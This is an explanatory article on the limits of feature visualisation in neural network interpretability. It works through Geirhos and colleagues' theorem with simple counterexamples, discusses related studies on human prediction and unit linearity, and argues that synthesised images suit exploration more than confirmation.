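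Two simple functions are enough to prove this. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the function has a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1, while another climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both fit the four facts, but at x = 0.5 one is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

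A limit on the function's slope helps only if it is tight. Both functions have a slope of 2 in their rising half, so a limit of 2 or more rules out neither. If the slope cannot exceed 1, only f(x) = x fits, and every prediction is exact. Geirhos and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks tend to be less steep, which may be one reason synthesised images from such a network helped people more. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error for exact prediction falls from half to a quarter of the range.

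Even for a linear function, the maximising input can fail to explain how ordinary inputs are handled once there are two input variables. Let a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and compare two weighted sums of them.

| Input (a, b) | 0.9a + 0.1b | 0.1a + 0.9b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), and neither has any ties. Searching for the maximum of either function returns the same input, two white pixels. But at (1, 0) one function is near its maximum and the other near its minimum, so these facts do not support even the weakest kind of prediction.

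The extremes determine only the sum of the two weights, so any two positive weights that add up to 1 would fit. An appendix to *Don't trust your eyes* wrongly lists linear functions with their minimum at (0, 0) among those that the four facts always determine. The paper's counterexample has its minimum at (0, 1) and its maximum at (1, 0), and the paper's conclusion for linear functions holds in both cases.

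### What changes with a limit on length

The result depends on limiting each input number separately. Under that constraint, the input that maximises a linear score has a 1 where the weight is positive and a 0 where it is negative, so it shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

If the input's length is limited to 1, as in the linear case at the start, the best inputs are (0.99, 0.11) for 0.9a + 0.1b and (0.11, 0.99) for 0.1a + 0.9b. Each scores 0.906 on its own function. Multiplying each input by that score gives the weights, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so the synthesised input and its score now determine the whole function. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this exception and add that a penalty could have the same effect even when each number has its own limits.

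The exception does not extend to nonlinear functions. Among inputs of length at most 1, |x₁| and x₁⁴ both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both are 0 wherever x₁ is 0. But at x₁ = 0.7, |x₁| is 0.7 and x₁⁴ is about 0.24, which are on opposite sides of the midpoint, 0.5.

Similarly, when a classifier uses scattering coefficients computed with real wavelets and no normalisation, each class score is piecewise linear, so a synthesised signal alone cannot determine the score for other signals. But the investigator also has the weights and every formula in the transform, and can compute the score for any signal. The theorem is about what can be learned from the synthesised signal alone, so it matters most when someone interprets that signal without checking other inputs.

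### How much the worst case matters

A guarantee for every function in a family is a demanding standard, and nobody chooses a real network's parameters to defeat a reader's predictions. The theorem also uses the worst error over all possible inputs, including images of pure static, so a picture could fail the standard even if it supported good predictions for nearly all photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues extend the theorem to networks trained to minimise their average error, but they choose the training data to suit the counterexample and spread the inputs evenly over all possible values. Nearly all such inputs look like static, so the proof does not establish that training on photographs would produce one of the troublesome functions.

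They reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. How often training produces them is unknown, and they think finding out would require a much better understanding of what networks learn from realistic data.

In a study by Borowski and colleagues, people who had seen synthesised images predicted better than chance which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly. Geirhos and colleagues don't think this contradicts their argument. A person's way of interpreting the images may work for one unit, but there is always another possible unit with the same images for which it would fail, and the person can't know in advance which of the two they are dealing with. The task was also easier than predicting responses to arbitrary inputs, because one photograph in each pair activated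 the unit very strongly and the other very weakly.

This reply shows that a guarantee is impossible, but not how often people will be wrong. The reply itself extends the argument to the strongest natural examples, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly near them. Yet natural examples helped people even more in the same study. A method can therefore fail the theorem's standard and still be useful in practice, and experiments are needed to measure how useful it is.

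The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1. They started gradient ascent from each unit's 20 strongest photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps, which would be zero for a linear function. Over the first few steps, units whose gradient changed direction less tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps. They also measured linearity by how far the search path strayed from a straight line, but this had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, but propose training networks to be more linear to test whether this makes them easier to understand.

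### Exploration and confirmation

On a conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is best for exploration and generating hypotheses, not for confirmation. In exploration, the investigator gets an idea from an image and then tests it on ordinary inputs. If the image for "cow" contains grass, the investigator can paste grass into other photographs and see whether the "cow" score rises. If the idea is wrong, the investigator loses only the time spent testing it. An investigator using an image for confirmation might, for example, see no grass in it and conclude that the network ignores grass.

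The paper also recommends running the activation check on every new synthesis method and always combining synthesised images with other evidence, such as dataset examples. Supporters of the method largely agree with the second point. *Feature Visualization* warns that a single extreme example can mislead, and checks its interpretations against dataset examples. The two sides disagree mainly about how much weight a synthesised image deserves before anyone has run these checks.

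A synthesised image deserves very little trust when the person interpreting it did not train the model. A model's owner can alter the model so that its synthesised images mislead while its accuracy barely changes, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on these images.

Some images are not useful even for exploration. In the experiment with planted features by Casper and colleagues, people who saw class images made with the Fourier method could only guess at the features, so the images would have been little help in forming a hypothesis. People who saw images from the best method were right about half the time, which is often enough to make their suggestions worth testing on the model.
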